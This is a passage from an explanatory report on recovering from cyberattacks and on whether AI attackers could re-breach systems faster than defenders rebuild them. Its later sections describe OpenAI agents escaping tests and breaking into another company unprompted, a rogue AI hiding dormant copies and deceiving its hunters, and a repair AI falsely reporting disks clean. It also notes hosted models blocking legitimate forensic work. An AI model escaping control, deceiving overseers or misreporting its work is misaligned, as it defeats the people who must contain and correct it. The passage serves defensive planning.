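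Replacing all credentials at once causes an outage for every program that needs one. If a company has 2,000 of these programs and its staff can update 100 an hour, the last program is back after 20 hours. An accurate record of which program uses which credential shortens the outage, because staff otherwise spend much of the time searching for this information. The best time to replace the credentials is when the company's systems are already offline for an isolated recovery, because the outage then causes much less disruption.

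Companies can also prepare for recovery by using tokens that expire within an hour and that programs renew automatically, which leaves fewer credentials to replace after an attack. A stolen token soon becomes useless, and staff have to replace only the few long-lived credentials that programs use to request new tokens. But an attacker who takes over the service that issues the tokens can create as many as they like, so the company has to protect that service as carefully as its domain controllers.

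The method fails if the list is incomplete. It can also fail at the help desk, because hundreds of employees will phone after a mass cancellation to say they can't log in, and an attacker can make the same call. Checking each caller's identity in person or by video is slow, but it prevents staff from giving the attacker a new password to replace the stolen one.

### Closing the entry route before reconnecting

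The planning model in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) divides the response for each part of a network into six stages: containment, assessment, preservation of evidence, eviction of the attacker, hardening and restoration. Hardening closes the weaknesses before the system returns to service. The automotive supplier's staff restored their machines without hardening them and lost some of them again about a day later.

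Staff work out how the attacker got in, install the fix while the system is still isolated, and then repeat the original attack to confirm that it fails. If no fix exists, they can switch off the vulnerable feature or put it behind a firewall.

How much this lengthens C depends on the fastest route still open, since the attacker can use it. Suppose an attacker could return through an exposed server in one day, a stolen remote-access password in five days, or a newly discovered flaw in 60 days, and each restoration takes ten days. With all three routes open, the system is clean 9% of the time. Closing the server raises this to 33%, and also cancelling the password raises it to 86%. Closing only the password route would change nothing, because the attacker would return through the server first.

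This method takes time for investigation, and staff may have to switch off some functions. It fails if the diagnosis is wrong, since an update does not fix a default password. The planning model treats progress on each part of the network as independent, which simplifies the calculation but fits some networks poorly. For example, a server can pass through all six stages and still be re-infected when it joins a compromised directory.

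### Replacing machines from signed images

An image is a copy of a disk with the operating system and programs already installed. Staff build it from trusted software on a separate server, add the latest updates, test it and digitally sign it. The signature lets other computers check that nobody has altered the image since. After an attack, staff delete the old machine instead of searching it for malware. They then check the image's signature, start a new machine from the image and connect the data.

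Replacing the system disk removes every foothold on the old one, including any that staff would have missed in a search. It can also be fast. In *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*, Platania, Obenshain and colleagues prepared replacement virtual machines in advance and swapped one in for a running machine in about eight seconds.

The swap didn't clean the data, because the new machine took over the old one's data disk. Checking and replacing data takes far longer. In the researchers' tests with seven servers, reading one terabyte took 2 hours 24 minutes, and copying a clean version from the other servers took 6 hours 17 minutes. Images therefore help most with machines that hold little data of their own, such as web servers. They save less time on physical PCs, where staff may have to visit each machine.

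Staff have to make a new image for every update and keep programs separate from data, so most of the work comes before any attack. Older applications are the hardest, because administrators may have adjusted them by hand for years without recording the changes.

A signature proves only that someone with the key approved the image. An attacker who controls the build server can add malware before the image is signed, and one who steals the key can sign their own image. Malware in a computer's firmware, the software built into its hardware, can also survive re-imaging. If the image contains the flaw that let the attacker in, every machine that staff build from it will too.

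### Rebuilding on a schedule

Scheduled recovery removes unnoticed intruders by rebuilding servers at regular intervals, as in FlipIt's model of a single server. Researchers in distributed computing have applied the idea to services that run on several servers, called replicas, which must agree on each answer. The service keeps working while one replica is being rebuilt, and an attacker must control several replicas at the same time to corrupt it.

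Suppose a service has *n* replicas and an attacker controls *f* of them. Those *f* may not answer, so the service must be able to act on *n* − *f* answers. But the missing answers could instead be from honest replicas with slow connections, in which case *f* of the answers that did arrive may be false. The *n* − 2*f* honest answers outnumber the false ones only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. A service therefore needs four replicas to tolerate one compromise and seven to tolerate two.

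Given enough time, an attacker could exceed any limit on the number of faulty replicas by compromising one after another. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a system that addresses this by recovering its replicas periodically. The system tolerates any number of compromises over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within one window of vulnerability. The window is roughly the longest time a compromised replica can go without recovery.

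Suppose staff rebuild one of seven replicas each day, so each is rebuilt once a week. An attacker compromises one replica at a time and needs to control three at once. If each compromise takes two days, an attacker who starts with a freshly rebuilt replica can control three after six days, one day before staff rebuild the first. If each takes three days, the attacker compromises the third on day nine but has already lost the first on day seven.

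*Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Long-Lived Systems*, by Rodrigues and Liskov, defines the attack window as the time a particular attack needs to compromise more replicas than the service can tolerate. The system is safe from that attack if its window of vulnerability is shorter than the attack window. The paper acknowledges that some attacks are too fast for any schedule. If every replica has the same flaw and one message can exploit it, an attacker can send that message to all of them at once.

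Rodrigues and Liskov also deal with replicas that a restart can't repair, for example because someone has replaced the disk that holds the clean software. In their design, a management system regularly requests a digital fingerprint of each replica's code, which a protected chip calculates and signs. If the fingerprint of the clean copy is wrong, the manager removes the replica and a spare takes over. The manager waits much longer before removing a replica that doesn't answer, because otherwise an attacker could flood honest replicas with traffic until they were removed, which would raise the share of remaining replicas that are compromised.

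Scheduled recovery uses a lot of resources, since seven servers do the work of one and have to exchange messages about every change. It also protects the accuracy of the service's answers better than the secrecy of its data, because an attacker may need to compromise only one replica to copy all the data.

### When the attacker delays the rebuild

Scheduled rebuilds are useful only if they happen on time. Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo (2005), in *How Resilient are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?*, point out that an attacker may be able to prevent this. Their example is CODEX, a system that divides a private key among several servers and periodically renews each server's share.

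In the attack they describe, one adversary breaks into just enough servers to reconstruct the key, slows their clocks and cuts their connections to the others. The servers put off renewing their key shares because, by their own clocks, the renewal isn't due. A second adversary breaks into the same servers one at a time and collects the shares. The designers assumed that renewals would happen often enough, but nothing in the system guaranteed it. Flooding the network can have a similar effect. Castro and Liskov accept that such an attack may lengthen their window, although they say their system can detect it and respond.

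A compromised server shouldn't control its own recovery. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, put the recovery schedule in a small separate subsystem with its own synchronised clocks and an isolated network. Platania and colleagues used a simpler arrangement, in which a computer on an isolated network controls the power switches of all the servers. The computer turns each server off and on again in turn, which an intruder on the server can't prevent, and the server restarts from a read-only disc.

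Sousa, Bessani and colleagues also let replicas report one another, so that a visibly misbehaving replica can be rebuilt before its scheduled turn. A report counts only if more replicas support it than the attacker could control, which stops compromised replicas from having honest ones rebuilt. If the replicas only suspect a fault, the rebuild waits for a reserved time slot, which keeps too many honest replicas from being out of service at once.

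A service of the usual kind needs six replicas instead of four to tolerate one compromised replica while another is being rebuilt. If a rebuild takes ten minutes, the reserved slots lengthen the time between each replica's scheduled rebuilds from one hour to two. The separate subsystem is also a new target. An attacker who gets into it can stop all the rebuilds, so its designers have to keep it small and isolated from everything else.

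### Changing the software at each rebuild

A server rebuilt from the same software has the same flaws as before. Garcia, Bessani and Neves (2011), in *Diverse OS Rejuvenation for Intrusion Tolerance*, note that the attacker can retake it quickly using knowledge from the first attack. They propose that each replica run different software after every recovery, such as another operating system. That would lengthen C, because the attacker has to find a new way in, and make it harder to take all the replicas with one attack. But the number of suitable operating systems is limited, and choosing a good combination is difficult.

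Platania and colleagues get far more variety by changing the program automatically. At every rebuild, a compiler uses a new random number to insert instructions that do nothing, swap others for equivalents and shuffle parts of the memory layout. The program does the same job, but an exploit written for the old version probably won't work on the new one, because many exploits depend on exactly where a program keeps its instructions and data in memory. The PHP2Shell attackers, for example, had to match their exploit to the memory layout of each firewall version.

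The rest of the rebuild combines several of the methods above. After restarting from the read-only disc, the server creates a new key, and a protected chip signs it. Once enough other replicas have accepted the new key, they ignore anything signed with the old one. The server can safely create the new key before the old one is cancelled because the restart has removed the intruder, who could otherwise copy it. The server then compares its data with the other replicas' data and fetches a clean copy if they differ.

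The researchers estimate that such a system, in their example with seven replicas and one rebuilt each day, has a 95% chance of surviving for 30 years, even with a terabyte of data. This requires each replica to have at least a 54% chance of going a year without a compromise if it is not rebuilt, which is equivalent to an average of about 20 months between successful attacks. Checking and copying a terabyte takes 8 hours 41 minutes, so the system could rebuild at most two replicas a day.

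The result depends heavily on a slow attacker. If each replica took an average of 30 days to compromise instead of 20 months, the system would have only about a 30% chance of lasting a month under the researchers' formula. They suggest estimating a replica's strength from security alerts and bug reports, but these describe past attackers and may not predict faster ones. The basic formula also assumes that recovery is instantaneous, though they also give a more cautious version that uses extra replicas.

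The method also assumes that replicas fail independently. Varying the memory layout makes this more plausible for exploits that depend on the layout, but it does not protect against a design flaw that every version shares. The researchers give the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary input field. A stolen administrator password that works on every replica would also defeat the method, and variety does not help against an attacker who floods the service with traffic.

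### Rebuilding when an intrusion seems likely

Rebuilding servers on a fixed schedule wastes effort on clean ones and leaves compromised ones running until their turn. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) instead uses a controller on each server to decide when to rebuild it. The controller can't observe a compromise directly, so it estimates the probability of one from security alerts.

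Suppose the controller estimates a 2% chance that a server is compromised, and a burst of alerts arrives that is 20 times as likely on a compromised server as on a clean one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the estimate rises to about 29%. Hammar proved that, against any given attacker strategy, an optimal strategy for the controller is to rebuild whenever the estimate passes a certain threshold. If the threshold were 25%, the controller would rebuild now. The controller can also have a maximum time between rebuilds, which limits how long an intruder can stay if no alerts arrive.

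Hammar tested the method on real servers, running ten kinds of simulated attack for two hours at a time. When the service started with three replicas, it was available about 99% of the time with the controllers, compared with 97% when each replica was rebuilt every 15 minutes, 93% when each was rebuilt every 25 minutes, and 8% with no rebuilding. On average, the controllers began a rebuild just over a minute after a compromise, compared with about six minutes on the 15-minute schedule. Both approaches spent about the same amount of time on rebuilds, so the improvement came from better timing.

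The test conditions favoured the controllers. Most attacks were noisy, with network scans and repeated password guesses, and the controllers' model of normal and suspicious alerts came from measurements on the same test network. Hammar and Stadler (2024) describe an earlier version of the design in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*. They assume that a rebuild finishes within one time step, which was a minute in the tests. That is realistic for a small web service but not for a server with a terabyte of data. Both versions rely on the attacker never reaching the protected part of the server where the controller runs.

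An attacker can also set off alerts on purpose to make the controllers rebuild clean servers. Hammar found that a strategy tuned to one predictable attacker was more vulnerable to this than one designed for an attacker who adapts, although the difference was fairly small in his tests.

The advantage over a fixed schedule shrinks as the alerts become less informative. An intruder who logs in with a valid password and does little that looks unusual may never raise the estimate above the threshold, and would then remain until the next scheduled rebuild. When detection is that poor, or an intrusion would be extremely damaging, Hammar's analysis supports rebuilding at regular intervals, regardless of alerts.

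## Could an AI attacker re-breach systems faster than defenders rebuild them?

The argument that AI could make recovery futile has four premises:

1. After every restoration, a way into the system remains or the attacker can find a new one.
2. AI shortens the attacker's return more than it shortens the defender's rebuild.
3. Defenders have to restore systems while the attacker can reach them.
4. The services that defenders need for rebuilding, such as login systems and software repositories, are under attack too.

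If all four are true, no system stays clean long enough to be useful. The first two are plausible for most of today's software. The third is usually false, because defenders can disconnect a system before they rebuild it. The fourth is false when only one firm is attacked, but it could be true if an attacker hit many organisations at once. The conclusion is therefore too strong in most cases. But an attacker who only wants disruption can still succeed, because the owner can't use a system while it is disconnected.

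What counts as "long enough" depends on the system. An online shop has to stay connected all day, but a payroll program that staff run for six hours a month on a computer with no network connection only has to work for those six hours.

### Will there always be another way in?

A careful recovery can remove footholds and cancel stolen passwords, so the first premise depends mostly on new flaws, which AI finds quickly. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that seven teams in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 54 new flaws in a target system in four hours of computing time. In OpenAI's July tests, agents got out through an unknown flaw about a day after staff closed the known ones.

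An attacker can break in through a flaw only if they can reach it and it gives them enough control. Each re-infection also gives staff a chance to find and fix the flaw behind it. Suppose a server has ten usable flaws, the attacker needs two days to find each one, and staff need five days to restore the server and fix the flaw. The attacker runs out of flaws after 70 days, but the server is clean for only 20 of those days. The attack could continue longer if staff misdiagnosed some of the break-ins or if software updates introduced new flaws.

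Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks defenders will eventually win this contest. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, July 2025) replies to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. Buterin argues that once good bug-finding AI is openly available, developers will use it to find all of a program's bugs before releasing it. He accepts that an attacker who got such a tool first would find many flaws in the short term. He also expects bugs to persist in software that isn't critical to security, and where the hard part is working out what people want the program to do.

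He supports the trend with a chart of falling bug rates from an AI-generated survey, which is weak evidence for such a large claim. His better argument is that if millions of superintelligent AI systems couldn't write code without such flaws, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

Buterin has since been more specific about how defenders might win. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) reports that he expects AI to make formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, one of the most important tools in cybersecurity. In September 2026, he said he was optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term and saw the transition as the main problem, Crowdfund Insider reported.

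A firm recovering from an attack in the next few years will be in that transition. It has to reinstall existing software, including old applications that nobody will verify. Even proving that a program is correct doesn't stop someone from logging in to it with a stolen password. The first premise is therefore reasonable for an ordinary company network. It is weaker for a small system with few connections and little code, which defenders can check thoroughly.

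### Does AI help the attacker more?

Attackers work mostly in software, so AI can speed up nearly everything they do. Defenders also have to move equipment, copy data and get people's approval. MalwareTech adds that a defender's AI has the harder job, because an attacker's AI usually gets immediate feedback on whether an attempt worked. A defender's AI has to determine where the intruder is, what they have taken and whether the response has contained them. It must do this using far more data and without shutting down services that people need.

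AI has already made one part of recovery, reconstructing the attack, much faster. David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, writes in SC Media that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct within hours the July attack, which involved more than 17,000 actions. The first models it tried were hosted by outside companies and blocked the work, because their safety rules couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran another model, GLM-5.2, on its own equipment. A firm that plans to use AI in a recovery may therefore need a model it can run itself, on machines the attacker hasn't reached.

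How much this helps depends on what else the recovery involves. The table divides a hypothetical ten-day recovery into four parts. Its last row assumes that the attacker, also using AI, returns four days after each restoration.

| Part of the recovery | Without AI | AI investigates and rebuilds ten times faster | AI also checks ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating and rebuilding | 4 days | 0.4 days | 0.4 days |
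| Checking restored systems | 3 days | 3 days | 0.3 days |
| Moving data and equipment | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Approvals and identity checks | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Time to restore (R) | 10 days | 6.4 days | 3.7 days |
| Clean share | 29% | 38% | 52% |

However good the AI becomes, this recovery will take at least three days unless the firm also changes how it moves data and makes decisions. Faster checking saves the most time after the first step, but it is also the riskiest part to hand over to the AI. If the AI misses an attacker's foothold, the time to re-compromise (C) is zero and recovering faster doesn't help.

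Automation is easier to justify for containment than for returning machines to service. MalwareTech recommends that firms let their security software isolate a machine and lock its user's account automatically in response to alerts that are rarely wrong, since staff can easily reverse both steps. A mistake briefly interrupts one employee's work. But if the firm wrongly reconnects a compromised machine, it could lose its network, so there is a much stronger case for waiting for a person to approve that decision.

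Defenders also have an advantage that the table leaves out. Even an attacker who exploits an unknown flaw lands on a network the defender controls, and has to act there in ways security software can detect. MalwareTech thinks firms should use this advantage by removing the passwords and connections an intruder would need next. Removing them lengthens C but doesn't speed up the rebuild.

The second premise is probably true for large networks in the near future, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. Suppose AI cuts C tenfold, from 600 days to 60, and R only by half, from ten days to five. The attacker has gained far more than the defender, but the system is still clean 92% of the time, down from 98%. For the conclusion to follow, C must become short compared with R and stay short after staff have fixed the flaws behind the earlier break-ins.

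### Disconnecting the system

The attacker's speed doesn't matter while staff rebuild a system in an isolated recovery environment. Most firms can isolate their own equipment by unplugging cables and switching off wireless connections.

The third premise is more plausible for systems in the cloud. A customer can't unplug a server in someone else's data centre and has to isolate it through the provider's control panel, but an attacker with an administrator account can undo the change there. However, the provider can disconnect the server or suspend the account, and the customer can often open a new account and rebuild there. The premise is strictly true only if nobody on the defenders' side is able and willing to cut the connection.

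Disconnecting a system from the network stops the attacker from controlling it from outside, but also stops customers and employees from using it over the network. This replaces the contest for control with an outage, which may help or hurt the attacker.

| What the attacker wants | What disconnection does |
|---|---|
| To copy data | Stops further copying, but doesn't recover what has gone |
| To collect a ransom | Adds to the pressure to pay, unless the victim can restore without paying |
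| To disrupt the victim | Gives the attacker at least part of what they wanted |
| To use the machines for computing or further attacks | Takes the machines away |

Disconnecting a machine from the network doesn't always stop the harm. If an attacker has switched on a freezer's defrost heater, the heater may keep running until somebody turns it off. Malware can also follow instructions it received before the machine was disconnected, such as deleting files at midnight.

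Most systems eventually have to be reconnected. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that if people relax containment of an AI system that has escaped human control before they have neutralised the threat, they are back where they started. The same is true of an ordinary intrusion if a stolen password still works when the firm reconnects.

Isolation therefore refutes the argument only if defenders use the time to make the system harder, though not necessarily impossible, to retake. If their work lengthens C from 15 minutes to two months, a ten-day rebuild gives clean service 86% of the time.

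### When the rebuilding services are under attack

A firm rebuilding its systems usually relies on outside services, such as software repositories, login services, and cloud providers. An attacker who controls one of these can compromise clean machines as staff build them. The malicious versions of Trivy came from its official sources, and the attackers who hit Stryker wiped machines with the company's own management tool.

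A well-prepared firm needs these services less. It can keep offline copies of installation files and signed images, local administrator accounts that don't depend on an outside login service, and a printed list of phone numbers. It can also arrange a second supplier. Suppose a firm has three sources of trusted software, and an attacker has a 20% chance of compromising each. If the three are independent, the chance of all three being compromised is 0.8%. If staff at all three sign in through the same login service, the chance could be close to 20%, because an attacker who takes over that service may get all three at once.

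Few firms know which of their suppliers depend on the same upstream supplier. Offline copies also go out of date, so a firm that rebuilds from last year's installation files has to get a year's updates before it can safely reconnect. A well-prepared firm can start rebuilding without outside services, but it will probably need some of them to finish.

No large attack has yet fully tested the fourth premise. The three hypothetical cases below show what would have to happen for the argument to succeed and what the attacker would gain.

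### One firm attacked while everyone else is working

Suppose an AI attacker breaks into a firm with 1,000 Windows machines and can retake any machine it can reach within 15 minutes. The staff rebuild 100 machines a day. If they do this on the open network, they lose each machine 15 minutes after finishing it, so on average only about one is clean at any moment. As long as the firm stays connected, the attacker can re-breach machines faster than the staff can rebuild them.

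If the firm disconnects everything instead, it can buy clean laptops, hire specialists, download software from suppliers that nobody has attacked, and take orders through a rented online service in the meantime. The third and fourth premises are both false. After ten days the firm has a clean network that accepts none of the old passwords.

The firm then reconnects one server to take orders from customers. Suppose the attacker always takes four days to find a new flaw in it. The damage then depends on how far the attacker can get from that server. If the attacker can reach everything else, the firm needs another ten-day recovery and is clean 29% of the time. If staff have blocked the server's connections to the rest of the network and can replace it from an image in four hours, the server is clean 96% of the time and the other 999 machines are unaffected.

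An attacker who wants lasting control of this firm will probably fail if its staff are competent and close the routes they find. An attacker who wants disruption has already caused a ten-day outage, which some firms wouldn't survive, and can cause shorter ones by attacking the order server again. A single victim therefore has more reason to fear its losses during the first recovery than endless re-infection.

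### Many organisations at once

Suppose an attacker compromises thousands of organisations in a few hours, along with the main login services, the control systems of the large cloud providers and the most widely used software repositories. All four premises are true at the start. A firm that disconnects is safe from further intrusion, but it has no trustworthy place to get software and can't use its usual cloud services.

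Specialists would also be scarce. If 5,000 firms needed their help, and they could help 100 firms at a time for ten days each, the last firm would be finished after 500 days. Faster attackers would make this worse mainly by breaching more firms before anyone disconnected. AI that could do part of the specialists' work would help more here than when only one firm is breached, because expert time would be the scarcest resource.

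The shared services would have to recover first, and they may depend on one another. The login provider's engineers might need software from the repository, while the repository's staff sign in through the login provider. Somebody would have to start from something that needs neither, such as an offline copy of the source code and a machine with local accounts. Power companies prepare for a similar problem by keeping some generators that can start without electricity from the grid. Once a few clean services were running, they could supply everyone else.

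To prevent recovery permanently, the attacker would also have to compromise the offline copies, or repeatedly retake each service soon after it reconnected. That is a much larger task than the first attack. The providers' engineers would be working on isolated systems, with the world's attention on them, and could reconnect one service at a time. Such an attack seems more likely to cause an outage of weeks or months than the permanent loss of every computer.

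Disruption would be much easier to sustain than control. An attacker wouldn't have to keep control of the repositories if people had stopped trusting them. One malicious program found in a repository after it reopened might make thousands of firms stop downloading until somebody had checked the rest. But an attacker who needed control would lose it over the machines of every organisation that disconnected.

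### A utility that can run by hand

Suppose an AI attacker takes over the computers of a water company with 40 pumping stations. Each station has switches and valves that a person can operate without a computer. The company disconnects the computers from the pumps and sends staff to run the pumps by hand.

The attacker's speed no longer affects the water supply. Water can keep flowing even if every computer in the company stays compromised for a month, so R can be long. The attacker also can no longer control the pumps, for example to damage the pipes or change the chemical treatment.

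Running a station by hand means staffing one post around the clock, which takes 168 hours of work a week, or slightly more than four people on 40-hour weeks. Staffing all 40 stations would take 168 people. A company with 60 trained operators could run 14 stations, so it would have to choose which districts to supply, ask for help or make people work longer. It would also lose remote billing, leak detection and much of its monitoring.

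An attacker seeking disruption would therefore cause some, but far less than by stopping the water. The worst outcome would be physical damage in the minutes before staff disconnected the computers, since reinstalling software doesn't repair a broken pump. Manual operation also fails if the pumps have no electricity, and many newer systems may have no manual controls. If a utility has kept manual controls and staff who know how to use them, the conclusion that no system can be useful is wrong for that utility, even if all four premises are true of its computers.

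### Criminals with AI and an AI acting for itself

Most of the argument so far applies to any attacker. But a criminal who uses AI and an AI that acts for itself would have different needs, and disconnection affects them differently.

A criminal's AI normally runs on rented servers or through an AI company's service, so cleaning the victim's machines doesn't weaken it, though the AI company might close the account. The criminal pays for every attempt and wants to profit, so a victim that has become hard to retake is usually a less attractive target than a new one. AI may also increase the number of such criminals. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* warns that AI which automatically exploits flaws gives unskilled attackers abilities far beyond their understanding. More attackers could then find any flaw a firm leaves open.

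An AI acting for itself might run on the machines that defenders are trying to clean. Each machine they wiped or switched off could then weaken it by reducing its computing power. It would also depend on electricity, networks and data centres, so it would gain little from an outage that shut them all down. It would need to control systems more than disrupt them, at least until it could manage without people.

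An AI attacker would also have to restore itself after every removal and keep each copy running long enough to be useful, which gives defenders an opening. The largest current models need specialised chips, so an office laptop couldn't run one, though it could hold a small program that gave the AI a way back in. Defenders would likely have to check almost any machine for such programs, but could look for the AI itself mostly in data centres.

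The July incident at OpenAI is the closest real example, and it falls between the two types. The agents broke into another company without being told to, but they ran on computers that OpenAI controlled and could switch off.

### Could people shut out a rogue AI?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants, including current and former officials, played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have spread through systems around the world.

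Players in all four exercises thought that critical infrastructure would probably be so compromised that it might be hard to recover, and they wanted backup systems. They also wanted to know what to unplug first, and doubted that the government could shut down only the right systems. In one exercise, players said they couldn't trust the telephone and data networks they would need to organise a response. These answers support the fourth premise less than they seem to, because in the scenario players were given, the AI had already spread everywhere. They are better evidence that officials don't think the United States has the backups, communications or plans needed for a recovery.

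Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, also for RAND, examines shutting down the whole internet. One way would be to switch off the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of them based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would work for about another day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but many other connections would remain.

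Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine, and coordinate this without the internet. Vermeer also considers setting off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics on the ground. He notes that if the AI could restore itself from backups afterwards, people would have crippled the equipment they needed to fight it. He concludes that none of the options he examined is likely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore essential.

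His conclusion applies to an AI that has already spread around the world. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or dividing up a network. A single firm or utility would use these measures, and the difficulty of shutting down the whole internet is not evidence that they would fail.

Gruetzemacher argues that an AI operating on a global scale would depend on data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Containment means cutting the AI off from these, and it succeeds even if the AI survives somewhere, as long as it can't act freely. Eliminating the AI is a separate step that has to come before recovery. He warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, deceive the people looking for it, and start again when they relax the restrictions. This is the problem of the surviving foothold on a much larger scale, and he has no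 tested method for confirming that the last copy is gone.

He is more hopeful about preparation. If a country has secure supplies of food, medicine and power, its leaders can order a shutdown knowing that the harm will be manageable, so they are more likely to order one in time. The water company with manual controls, for example, can switch off its computers without first working out how quickly it can clean them.

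*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from a superintelligence. The post points out that the same safeguards would work whether the superintelligence acted on its own or obeyed a hostile state or a criminal.

### Who checks the repair tools?

AI-assisted repair assumes that defenders can trust their own AI. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) objects that nobody in the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski adds in the same discussion that AI would produce all the defensive technology, and that the best systems would be allied with one another. Those systems could fail to produce a defence that would stop them, or produce a poor one.

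Tom Davidson thinks people might notice if they asked human experts for their best ideas and compared these with the AI's, since a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubts that such gaps would persuade enough people, because there would always be an innocent explanation. He also fears that trustworthy AI would lose if it were six months behind the most powerful system, while Davidson thinks six months matters little when building physical infrastructure takes years.

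They are debating how to defend humanity in general, and neither discusses rebuilding computers. Their disagreement still matters for recovery, because an AI that searched a disk for footholds could leave one in place and report that the disk was clean. Staff would struggle to catch this, since a false report of a clean disk looks the same as a true one.

Defenders can avoid some of this risk by replacing systems instead of searching them. Staff can confirm that a new machine matches a trusted image by comparing two digital fingerprints, which a short, well-understood program can calculate, so no AI has to judge whether anything looks suspicious. But the image must date from before the untrusted AI could have altered it, and older images contain more known flaws.
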